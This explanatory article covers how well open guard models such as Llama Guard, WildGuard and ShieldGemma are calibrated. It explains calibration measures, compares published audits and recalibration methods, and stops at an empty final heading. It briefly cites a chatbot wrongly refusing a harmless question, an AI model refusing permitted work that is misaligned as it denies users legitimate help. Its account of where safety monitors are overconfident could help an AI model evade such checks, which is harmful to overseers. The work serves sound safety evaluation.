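# How well calibrated are open guard models such as Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard?

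## What does a guard model output, and when is that output calibrated?

A guard model is a language model that labels text in a chatbot conversation as safe or unsafe. A company that runs a chatbot can use guard models to check users' messages before the chatbot receives them and the chatbot's replies before users see them. If a guard model labels a message unsafe, the surrounding software blocks it, replaces it with a stock refusal or passes it to a person. Developers usually build a guard model by taking a fairly small general-purpose language model and training it further on conversations labeled for safety.

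Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are open guard models, which means their developers publish the trained weights. Anyone can run them and read the probability behind a label such as "unsafe", then test those probabilities against labelled messages. If a model is calibrated and assigns "unsafe" a probability of 90% on each of a thousand messages, roughly 900 of them should be unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad audit of this kind in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They left out commercial moderation services because outsiders cannot simply read those services' scores as probabilities.

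### What the three families take in and return

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, built on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2 (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). Its input consists of a numbered list of unsafe categories with a description of each, a statement of whose messages to judge, the conversation, and the required answer format. It outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe". After "unsafe", it adds a second line with the codes of the violated categories, such as O3 for criminal planning.

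Because the input states whose messages to judge, one model can do two jobs. In prompt classification, it judges whether the user's message is unsafe. In response classification, it judges whether the chatbot's reply is unsafe, given the user's message. Inan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo, where the question is harmless but the reply is criminal planning. The opposite case is probably more familiar. A user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, so the prompt is unsafe but the response is safe.

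"Llama Guard" now names a family. Llama Guard 2 and 3 have 8-billion-parameter versions, and Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters.

The Allen Institute for AI released WildGuard in June 2024. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) trained it from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 86,759 items. It takes the user's message and the chatbot's reply together and outputs three yes-or-no answers in a fixed order: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. If there is no reply yet, that slot is left empty and the last two answers are "N/A".

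Rao and colleagues ask about refusal separately because a refusal can be a mistake without being harmful. In one of their training examples, a user asks how to cut through the noise to find the truth, and the chatbot declines, saying this might mean getting around protected information. The correct labels are "no" for a harmful prompt, "yes" for a refusal and "no" for a harmful reply. WildGuard always writes its verdict on the reply's harmfulness last, and a language model's next word depends on the words it has already written, so the probability of that verdict depends on the earlier ones.

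Google's ShieldGemma followed in July 2024, in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, give the model a text and one written policy, for instance a rule against hate speech, and ask whether the text violates it. The answer begins with "Yes" or "No". The text can be a user's message or a chatbot's reply, with the user's message as context. Zeng and colleagues strongly advise using the model only for the scores of those two words, which they call scoring mode, and they recommend that deployers adjust the threshold to their own use. (The later *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) is about moderating images, so it concerns a different tool.)

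WildGuard prints only a binary output, but its weights are public, and Liu and colleagues read probabilities from it in the same way as from the other models. Zeng and colleagues list WildGuard among the tools that give no probability, and they report no probability-based scores for it.

### From verdict token to probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. At the position where the guard model gives its label, only two of these scores are of interest: the score of the verdict token that means unsafe and the score of the one that means safe. The words differ between models ("unsafe" and "safe", "yes" and "no", "harmful" and "unharmful"). The arithmetic is the same for all of them. Liu and colleagues apply a softmax to the two scores, which means raising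 *e* to each score and dividing by the sum:

$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

Here $z_u$ is the score of the unsafe token and $z_s$ is the score of the safe token. The unsafe probability depends only on their difference, as the right-hand form shows. If the unsafe token scores 3 points higher, the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-3}) \approx 1/1.05 \approx 0.95$. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 5 gives 0.993, and above about 7 the probability hardly changes as the difference grows. A guard model with large score differences therefore outputs probabilities close to 0 or 1.

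The softmax over the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens discards the probability the model gave to all other tokens. Suppose the full distribution puts 0.76 on "unsafe", 0.04 on "safe" and 0.20 on everything else. Rescaling turns 0.76 into 0.76/0.80, or 0.95. The discarded probability should be small for a model trained extensively to answer with one of those two words. If it isn't, the rescaled score doesn't show how likely the model was to write something else.

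Some guard models have more than two verdicts. Qwen3Guard, a newer family, adds "controversial" between safe and unsafe (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026, *TWGuard*), so anyone measuring its calibration on two labels first has to decide whether to count "controversial" as safe or unsafe.

The formula in Zeng and colleagues has two extra settings:

$$p(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+\alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T}+e^{LL(\text{No})/T}+2\alpha}$$

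$LL$ is the log-likelihood of the token. With $T=1$ and $\alpha=0$, the values used in the paper's benchmark comparison, the formula reduces to the softmax above. A positive $\alpha$ pulls every probability toward one half. For example, if "Yes" has probability 0.95 and "No" has 0.05, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 lowers the result to 0.875.

The setting $T$ is the temperature. Dividing the scores by a $T$ of 2 halves the difference of 3 in the earlier example to 1.5, and the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82. A $T$ below 1 moves probabilities closer to 0 or 1. Neither change moves an item across 0.5, so the labels at that threshold don't change. Temperature scaling recalibrates a model by fitting only $T$ on labelled data. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, recommended it for neural networks in general because it was the simplest method and, to their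 surprise, often the most effective.

A guard model can also work without a verdict token. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which hides parts of the text and measures how well it can fill them in, once assuming the text is unsafe and once assuming it is safe. The difference between the two results replaces $z_u - z_s$ in the first formula. This substitution assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common.

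Some of the measures below use the unsafe probability, and others use confidence. The unsafe probability is the probability the model gives to the "unsafe" label, and it runs from 0 to 1. Confidence is the probability of whichever label the model chose, so with two labels it runs from 0.5 to 1. For example, a message with an unsafe probability of 0.05 gets the label "safe" with a confidence of 0.95.

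### When the probability is calibrated

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Liu and colleagues use the standard formal definition. Write $\hat y$ for the label the model chose, $y$ for the true label and $\hat p$ for the confidence. The model is perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A model is calibrated if, among all the items on which it has confidence *p*, a share *p* of its labels is right. Calibration describes groups of items, because the model's label on a single item is either right or wrong. Those groups come from a particular dataset, and the model's labels are judged against the labels in that dataset, so a guard model that is calibrated on one dataset may be poorly calibrated on another.

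No real dataset has enough items at a confidence of exactly 0.9137 to check the definition directly. Researchers sort the items into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the result:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$N$ is the number of items, $M$ the number of bins and $|B_m|$ the number of items in bin $m$. Each bin contributes the absolute difference between its share of correct labels and its mean confidence, weighted by the bin's share of all items. Liu and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Because confidence is never below 0.5, only the top eight bins can contain items.

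For example, suppose a guard model labels 100 messages. It labels 80 of them with confidence 0.98 and gets 66 right. It labels the other 20 with confidence 0.70 and gets 14 right.

| Confidence | Items | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of items × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 80 | 66 | 0.825 | 0.155 | 0.124 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.124, so the ECE is 12.4%, all of it from the confident group. Liu and colleagues write that people typically consider an ECE above 10% poor calibration. By that convention, this imaginary guard is poorly calibrated, although 80 of its 100 labels are right.

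A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, meaning the model is right less often than its confidence implies, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The toy guard's point at 0.70 confidence is on the diagonal, but its point at 0.98 is well below it, at an accuracy of 0.825. The plot alone doesn't show how many items each point represents (here, the overconfident point represents four times as many as the other), so Liu and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above each diagram.

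In a group of only 20 items, chance alone can move a perfectly calibrated guard's accuracy by about ten percentage points in either direction, so 14 correct could easily have been 12 or 16. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these chance errors don't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated guard would show an ECE above zero on a finite sample.

A guard can have an ECE of zero while missing every unsafe message, and measuring ECE on more data does not fix this. Suppose 30% of the messages in a dataset are unsafe, and a guard returns an unsafe probability of 0.30 for every message. It labels every message safe with a confidence of 0.70 and is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero.

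ECE can also hide miscalibration when it pools the two labels. Suppose a guard labels 50 messages unsafe and 50 safe, all with a confidence of 0.90. If 40 of the unsafe labels and all 50 of the safe labels are right, overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence and gives an ECE of zero. But only 80% of the unsafe labels are right, so the guard is overconfident for anyone who acts on them.

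### The other measures

Because of such gaps, researchers often report two other scores alongside ECE. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues used both in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) to make sure that their findings did not depend on the choice of ECE. Lek and colleagues apply them to guard models.

The **Brier score** is the mean squared difference between the unsafe probability $\hat p_i$ and the label $y_i$, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe:

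$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

**Negative log-likelihood** (NLL) takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, averages it and flips the sign:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[y_i\log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both scores, and NLL penalizes confident mistakes most heavily. The toy guard has a Brier score of 0.177 and an NLL of 0.683, while a guard that answered 0.5 to everything would get 0.25 and 0.693. The toy guard is clearly better on the Brier score but barely better on NLL, even though it gets four labels in five right. Its 14 mistakes at a confidence of 0.98 make up about 80% of its total NLL. If it had given the 80 messages it scored at 0.98 a confidence of 0.825, its actual accuracy on them, its NLL would have been 0.493 with every label unchanged.

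Both scores improve when a model is better calibrated, but also when it gets better at telling safe from unsafe, so a lower Brier score does not by itself prove better calibration. The useless guard that always outputs 0.30 has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is 0.21, worse than the toy guard's.

Most papers on guard models lead with measures of how well a model separates safe items from unsafe ones, regardless of the exact probabilities it gives. **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of unsafe calls that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the model catches). With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, F1 is 0.72. F1 depends on the threshold above which an item is called unsafe. If the threshold is 0.5, unsafe probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same. Lek and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 for every model, while Zeng and colleagues report F1 at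 the best threshold for each model that gives probabilities, so F1 figures from the two papers are not directly comparable.

**AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers all thresholds instead of depending on one. It is high when the model scores unsafe items above safe ones. Inan and colleagues chose it because it helps a deployer pick a threshold that balances precision and recall. AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling preserves that order, so it can change a guard model's ECE a great deal without changing its AUPRC.

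The **base rate** is the share of a dataset's items that are labeled unsafe, and it varies widely between datasets. Chu and colleagues built a set of 18,134 Taiwanese prompts and chose a base rate of 7.18% to reflect real conversations between users and chatbots. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, the WildGuard test prompts have a base rate of 44%, and two other prompt sets contain no safe items.

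A change in the base rate of unsafe messages can be enough to make a guard model miscalibrated. Suppose a guard catches 90% of unsafe messages and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If 44% of all messages are unsafe, about 93% of the messages it flags are unsafe, but that falls to about 58% if only 7% of all messages are unsafe. The guard still gives any particular message the same score, so a probability that was calibrated at the first base rate is far too high at the second.

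### Why a deployer cares

A deployer who sets a threshold or sends doubtful cases to human review is treating the score as a probability. If letting an unsafe message through is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the sensible rule is to block whenever the unsafe probability exceeds 0.10, but only if a score of 0.10 means that one in ten such messages is unsafe. Human review depends on calibration even more directly. If the operator of the toy guard sends every message with a confidence below 0.90 to a reviewer and trusts the rest, the stated confidence of 0.98 implies fewer than two mistakes among the 80 messages that nobody reviews, but there are 14. The reviewer sees the other 20 messages and can correct at most six errors. A deployer with plenty of labelled messages from its own traffic can avoid part of the problem by choosing the threshold from those data, since that requires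 only a good ranking. However, Lek and colleagues note that the mix of safe and unsafe traffic is often unknown in practice. Some guards also produce too few distinct scores to give the deployer much choice of threshold. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and when the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of safe messages, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

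## How large are the measured calibration errors?

The published errors are large enough to make thresholds and review queues based on the models' probabilities unreliable. In four audits that each covered several released guard models, a model's average expected calibration error (ECE) was between about 6% and 29%, and mostly between 10% and 25%. A single model's error can also vary widely between prompt sets. In one audit, WildGuard's ECE was 4.4% on one set and 33.8% on another.

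### The four audits

Liu and colleagues tested nine models: WildGuard, the first three releases of Llama Guard, a stricter and a more lenient version of NVIDIA's Aegis Guard, two classifiers from HarmBench (a benchmark of attacks on chatbots), and MD-Judge. They tested all nine on four sets of responses, but only six on the seven sets of prompts, because the HarmBench classifiers and MD-Judge only judge responses. Since the models and datasets sort harm into different categories, they reduced every label to safe or unsafe. They left out ShieldGemma because it checks one policy per run and the public datasets don't follow its policies.

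The datasets vary widely in size and origin. ToxicChat contains 2,853 prompts that people typed into an online demo of the chatbot Vicuna. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful prompts that its makers wrote by hand. BeaverTails and SafeRLHF, which pair prompts with replies, are much larger than the audit needed, so Liu and colleagues used 2,000 pairs from each.

On prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2. The ECE was below 10% in only 11 of the audit's 78 combinations of a model and a dataset.

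Lek and colleagues measured twelve released guards and their own LLaDA-Guard on three sets of prompts, three sets of responses and PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. Their averages combine prompts and responses. Llama Guard 3 had the lowest average calibration error of the released guards, at 9.5%, followed by WildGuard at 10.9%. ShieldGemma ranged from 11.9% to 19.8% depending on its size, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had 13.8%, and the smallest of IBM's Granite Guardian models had 25.8%. LLaDA-Guard's error was lower than all of these, at 8.8%.

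These researchers were promoting their own model, LLaDA-Guard, partly on its good calibration. Its average ECE is less than one percentage point below Llama Guard 3's, and that lead depends on a single dataset, BeaverTails. Without it, Llama Guard 3 would average 6.7% and LLaDA-Guard 7.9%. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest ECE of the thirteen models on only one of the seven datasets. It has a real advantage, though a weaker one than being "best calibrated", in that it doesn't do very badly on any dataset. Its highest ECE is 16.0%, while every other model exceeds 21% on at least one dataset.

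The figures for the rival models are probably more useful to a deployer than the figure for LLaDA-Guard, although the researchers' choices affect those too. For example, they ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe, because it had the best classification scores in that mode, but its probabilities may be better calibrated in another mode.

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) covers the most models, testing 18 on 10 benchmarks. They come from the Granite Guardian, Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and GuardReasoner families. GuardReasoner models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. ECE ranged from 6% to 28%. These figures are most likely averages over the benchmarks, because results on single datasets in the other audits range from 2% to 68%.

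The researchers in that study wanted to save money by having a small guard check every message and pass only the uncertain ones to a larger guard. An overconfident small guard passes on too few messages, so they recalibrated the guards before setting the confidence cutoff. A 2-billion-parameter guard paired with an 8-billion-parameter one came within one percentage point of the larger model's accuracy and cost 55% less.

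The fourth audit also includes ordinary chat models. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, gave four released guards and six general-purpose language models the same items, about 200 from each of six benchmarks, half of them harmful. For each guard, Hu rescaled the probabilities of the model's own pair of verdict tokens, much as Liu and colleagues did. The average ECE was 15.5% for Llama Guard 3, 9.2% for WildGuard, 17.8% for the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma and 7.6% for an Aegis Guard. (One of the six benchmarks is ToxiChat, which comes from Reddit and is a different dataset from ToxicChat.)

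The two low figures are probably too low, because WildGuard and Aegis Guard trained on data that overlap with the benchmarks named after them, and models tend to perform better on data they have seen. Hu reports an average ECE of 13% over the combinations of guard and benchmark with no documented overlap. The general-purpose models averaged 20.5%, so training for moderation seems to go with better calibration. However, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B averages about 14% over the same six benchmarks, which is lower than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma.

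The table gives each model's average ECE in percent. The figures in brackets are its lowest and highest results on a single dataset.

| Guard model | Liu and colleagues, prompts | Liu and colleagues, responses | Lek and colleagues, both | Hu, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 (9.0–68.1) | 22.7 (14.2–29.1) | – | – |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 (12.2–34.7) | 23.2 (12.8–29.9) | – | – |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 16.1 (7.6–33.4) | 24.0 (11.1–32.3) | 9.5 (2.5–26.6) | 15.5 |
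| Llama Guard 4 | – | – | 12.7 (3.4–27.1) | – |
| WildGuard | 14.4 (4.4–33.8) | 18.8 (12.8–23.3) | 10.9 (2.1–23.8) | 9.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | – | – | 19.8 (6.4–42.4) | – |
| ShieldGemma 9B | – | – | 11.9 (2.5–21.1) | 17.8 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | – | – | 16.1 (4.2–35.5) | – |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | – | 13.8 (3.2–26.9) | – |
| Granite Guardian 2B | – | – | 25.8 (3.3–65.4) | – |
| Granite Guardian 5B | – | – | 11.8 (2.5–29.5) | – |
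| MD-Judge | – | 11.4 (7.7–17.7) | – | – |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | 28.0 (15.1–52.5) | – | – |
| LLaDA-Guard | – | – | 8.8 (1.9–16.0) | – |

Figures in different columns come from different datasets, so differences across a row don't show that a model improved or got worse. Results from two audits of the same model can differ by several points.

Some of the error in these figures is due to chance. If a perfectly calibrated guard labeled 140 of 200 items with a confidence of 0.98 and spread the other 60 evenly over four lower bins, its expected ECE would be about 3%. With 2,000 items, it would be about 1%. Chance matters most for Hu's benchmarks and for small sets such as SimpleSafetyTests. It can't explain averages of 15% or 25%, but a result of 3% or 4% on a small dataset is hard to distinguish from perfect calibration.

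### What the Brier score and NLL add

Lek and colleagues also report the Brier score and NLL, and the models' ranking depends on the score. Among the released guards, Llama Guard 3 has the lowest ECE and the lowest Brier score (0.098). The 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian has the lowest NLL (0.35), ahead of the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma (0.40) and Llama Guard 3 (0.47). LLaDA-Guard does better than all of them on both Brier score (0.085) and NLL (0.33), which supports the researchers' case better than its narrow lead on ECE does.

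Llama Guard 4's ECE of 12.7% and Brier score of 0.13 are mid-range among the guards, but its NLL of 1.69 is unusually high, well above the 0.69 a guard would get by outputting 0.5 for every message.

The likely explanation is a fairly small number of extremely confident mistakes. A single item's NLL has no upper limit. If a guard gives the true label a probability of one in a billion, that item adds about 21 to the total before averaging, as much as 30 items whose true labels each get a probability of 0.5. The same item adds at most 1 to the Brier score total. In ECE, it counts as one more wrong label in the top bin, whether the guard's confidence was 99% or 99.9999999%. A deployer who looked only at ECE would miss this difference between Llama Guard 4 and its neighbours.

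### The spread across datasets

WildGuard's average ECE of 14.4% on prompts combines seven results that vary widely. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, 5.0% on XSTest, 6.3% on the HarmBench prompts and 12.0% on the Aegis prompts. The ECE was just under 20% on both ToxicChat and WildGuardMix, the test set from WildGuard's own makers, and 33.8% on OpenAI Moderation, a set of 1,680 prompts labelled for eight kinds of harm.

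A guard that states 95% confidence and is right 61% of the time is off by 34 percentage points. An operator whose traffic resembles OpenAI Moderation could make little use of probabilities with errors that large, while an operator using the same model on traffic like XSTest could trust them almost as stated. The average reported in the paper does not show this difference.

Averages also hide which model is better calibrated for a given kind of traffic. Llama Guard 3 is close behind WildGuard on prompts, with an average ECE of 16.1%, but the gap varies widely by dataset. Llama Guard 3's ECE is 13.9% on OpenAI Moderation, 20 points lower than WildGuard's, and 33.4% on the Aegis prompts, 21 points higher. Lek and colleagues found a similar split with partly different datasets. In their results, Llama Guard 3 did much better on OpenAI Moderation (7.1% against 20.6%) and much worse on BeaverTails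 (26.6% against 12.7%). Someone choosing between the two would do better to compare them on the dataset most like their own traffic than to rely on the averages.

The averages in Liu and colleagues are also fragile because two of the seven prompt sets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, contain no safe items. On these two sets, accuracy is just the share of unsafe prompts that the guard catches. A guard that called every prompt unsafe with full confidence would have an ECE of zero on them, even though it couldn't tell safe prompts from unsafe ones.

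Liu and colleagues came close to this extreme in one of the audit's experiments, which tested a correction called contextual calibration. It divides the probability of each verdict by the probability the guard gives that verdict on an input with no content, here a single space. WildGuard gives a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200, and a prompt with an unsafe probability of 1% moves to about 67%. With the correction, WildGuard's ECE was only 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and 0.1% on the HarmBench prompts, but it rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation.

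Without the two sets that contain only unsafe examples, the average ECEs of the six models that judge prompts range from 15.5% to 20.7%, compared with 14.4% to 28.5% when all sets are included. The lenient version of Aegis Guard then has the lowest average, and the first Llama Guard no longer has the highest. Leaving out only the HarmBench prompts, where the first Llama Guard's ECE was 68.1%, would lower its average from 28.5% to 21.9%.

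The average error also depends on how the datasets are weighted. The published average counts each dataset equally, so the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests have as much influence as the 2,853 of ToxicChat. Weighting each dataset by its number of prompts gives the first Llama Guard an average of 18.3% and WildGuard 21.0%. This reverses their order, since Llama Guard has the highest published average on prompts and WildGuard the lowest. Neither weighting is correct, because no deployer's traffic mixes these seven datasets in either proportion, but a ranking that changes so easily is a poor basis for choosing a guard.

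Lek and colleagues have the opposite problem with PHTest, which contains only safe prompts, so a guard that never flagged anything would look ideal. The smallest Granite Guardian has an ECE of 65.4% on PHTest, and leaving PHTest out lowers that model's average ECE from 25.8% to 19.2%. Leaving it out also swaps the order of the two released guards with the lowest averages, because WildGuard drops to 8.8% while Llama Guard 3 rises slightly to 9.8%.

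Even within one dataset, the error can depend on which chatbot wrote the response. Liu and colleagues divided a dataset of jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a chatbot's safety training) and chatbot responses into ten subsets, one for each chatbot. WildGuard's ECE for responses was 13.1% on the whole dataset. On the subsets, it ranged from 9.2% for Qwen's responses to 37.3% for Koala's, with an average of 19.8%.

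This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The subsets contain between 33 and 69 replies, so chance accounts for a good part of the differences. Splitting a dataset also tends to raise the average ECE. If a guard is overconfident on one chatbot's replies and underconfident on another's, the errors cancel when the replies share a bin, but not when ECE is calculated separately for each chatbot. For the same reason, the single figure for the whole set can understate the error for an operator, who runs one chatbot at a time.

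### Where the 10% line comes from

Liu and colleagues cite no source for the convention that an ECE above 10% is poor. The wording in other papers on guard models roughly fits this convention. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) calls a simple classifier based on word counts poorly calibrated at 13.11%, and *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* calls a guard with an ECE of 4.3% well calibrated. Neither derives a cutoff. The 10% limit is a rule of thumb, and the verdict on these models depends heavily on the limit chosen. At 5%, no released guard passes on average in any of the four audits. Of the twelve released guards in Lek and colleagues, one passes at 10% and eight pass at 15%.

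Any single limit has a deeper problem, because a ten-point error does more harm in some cases than in others. Suppose two guards each have an ECE of 10%. The first labels messages with 98% confidence and is right 88% of the time. An operator who trusts that confidence expects 2 mistakes in 100 and gets 12, six times as many, and probably nobody reviews those messages because the confidence is so high. The second labels them with 60% confidence and is right 50% of the time. The operator expects 40 mistakes in 100 and gets 50, but those messages would go to a reviewer anyway.

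A more sensible limit would depend on how the model is used. An operator who reviews only the doubtful messages needs accurate probabilities for the others, and one who blocks messages above a threshold needs accurate probabilities near that threshold. ECE does not directly measure either, though an ECE of 25% is a problem for almost any use.

### How much of the error recalibration removes

*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* reports that recalibration brought the ECE below 2.5% in most cases. The researchers tried temperature scaling and two more flexible methods, Platt scaling and isotonic regression. Platt scaling fits an offset as well as a slope to the guard's scores, so it can shift all of them toward "safe" or "unsafe". Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which allows a different correction at each level of the score.

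Liu and colleagues got a much smaller drop from temperature scaling, so the errors in the table may be more than a minor nuisance. Scaling lowered WildGuard's average error on prompts from 14.4% to 14.0% and the first Llama Guard's from 28.5% to 26.3%, and it left Llama Guard 3's at 16.1%.

The main reason is probably the data used for fitting. Liu and colleagues fitted each model's temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other datasets, reasoning that deployers often have no labelled data. For the first Llama Guard, this cut the ECE on XSTest from 20.5% to 9.4% but raised it on OpenAI Moderation from 9.0% to 12.0%. One temperature cannot suit all the datasets because they need different corrections.

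Temperature scaling reduces the error much more when the temperature is fitted on data that resemble the test data. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, and the ECE of the six general-purpose models fell to between a third and a sixth of its original value. A single temperature reduced the error of the guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* from 4.3% to 1.5%. Liu and colleagues found that a temperature fitted on 100 items set aside from WildGuardMix's training data reduced the error on WildGuardMix more than one fitted on XSTest did. An operator that can label some of its own traffic can therefore probably remove much of the error, at least until the traffic changes.

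## Are the models overconfident, and which mistakes do they make?

Most released guards are overconfident on most of the datasets tested. The evidence comes from reliability diagrams, fitted temperatures, and comparisons of ECE with the share of labels a guard gets wrong. ECE alone can't show overconfidence because it doesn't distinguish confidence that is too high from confidence that is too low.

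The guards differ more in the kinds of mistakes they make. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma mostly miss harmful content, while WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian flag many harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### What the reliability diagrams show

Liu and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for the prompts and responses in WildGuardMix and HarmBench. On the WildGuardMix prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence.

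The first Llama Guard is overconfident on these prompts. It labels about 28% of them wrongly, yet its confidence is above 90% on most of them. That confidence would be justified only if nearly all of the mistakes fell among the remaining prompts, and the guard's ECE of 28.6% on the same data rules that out.

In their appendix, Liu and colleagues list the three Llama Guards, WildGuard and both HarmBench classifiers as overconfident. They name MD-Judge and both the stricter and the more lenient Aegis Guard as exceptions. In their main text, however, they treat the lenient Aegis Guard's histogram as a milder case of the same trend, since it also has more predictions above 90% confidence than below.

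Even Aegis Guard must be overconfident on at least some of the HarmBench prompts, in both its lenient version (ECE 59.4%) and its strict version (ECE 50.5%). Confidence is never below 50% and accuracy is never above 100%, so underconfidence alone could not produce an ECE above 50%.

The evidence that MD-Judge is not overconfident is stronger. Temperature scaling raised its ECE on all four sets of responses, from an average of 11.4% to 14.5%. If the fitted temperature was above 1, as it would be for most of these guards, scaling pulled probabilities toward 50% that were not too extreme already.

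### How close the guards are to certainty

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) mainly studies how guards react to reworded replies, but it also measures the calibration of six guards on replies from BeaverTails. Pinneri and Louizos then fitted a separate temperature for each guard, with an upper limit of 5.0.

| Guard model | Accuracy (%) | Error rate (%) | ECE (%) | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling (%) |
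|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 68.4 | 31.6 | 28.7 | 5.0 | 18.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 72.4 | 27.6 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 17.4 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 80.1 | 19.9 | 4.7 | 1.13 | 5.6 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 81.2 | 18.8 | 8.7 | 0.96 | 8.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 5.0 | 32.2 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6 | 52.4 | 48.4 | 5.0 | 38.5 |

For Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the ECE is only a few points below the error rate. This is about as bad as overconfidence can get, because a guard that is overconfident in every bin can't have an ECE above its error rate. In such a bin, the gap is the mean confidence minus the accuracy. Confidence is at most 1, so the gap is at most 1 minus the accuracy, which is the bin's share of wrong labels. Adding up the bins gives

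$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr) = \text{error rate}$$

If a guard is overconfident throughout, its calibration error is lower than its error rate by 1 minus its mean confidence. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, the difference is 2 percentage points, so under that assumption its mean confidence is 98%, although it is right only 72% of the time. Such a confidence score gives an operator almost no information beyond the label itself.

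The 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian, by contrast, has an ECE of 8.7%, less than half its error rate of 18.8%, so its mean confidence can't be higher than about 90%. It too makes many mistakes, but its confidence is well below 100% on part of the data.

The fitted temperatures also suggest overconfidence. Those for Llama Guard and ShieldGemma reached the upper limit of 5.0, so the best temperatures may be higher, and we can't tell from these figures which family is more overconfident. A temperature of 5.0 already reduces a score difference of 5 to 1, which lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 73%, close to Llama Guard 3's actual accuracy.

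Granite Guardian's temperatures are close to 1, so temperature scaling hardly changes its scores. The larger model's remaining calibration error of 8.7% probably doesn't come from general overconfidence, since a higher temperature would have reduced that. The model may be overconfident in one label and underconfident in the other.

ShieldGemma's rows need more caution. Its accuracy was 48% on the sample of BeaverTails that Liu and colleagues used, only three percentage points more than a guard would get by calling every reply safe. Lek and colleagues got much better results on BeaverTails with the 9-billion-parameter version.

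In Hu's figures, each guard's ECE is also below the ceiling set by its error rate. Half of the items are harmful, so a guard's error rate is roughly the average of its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. Llama Guard 3 has an error rate of about 19.7% and an ECE of 15.5%, while WildGuard has an error rate of about 12.0% and an ECE of 9.2%. The gap is wider for Aegis Guard, with an error rate of about 17.7% and an ECE of 7.6%, which is consistent with the earlier audit, where it was among the exceptions.

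### Does the first audit respect the ceiling?

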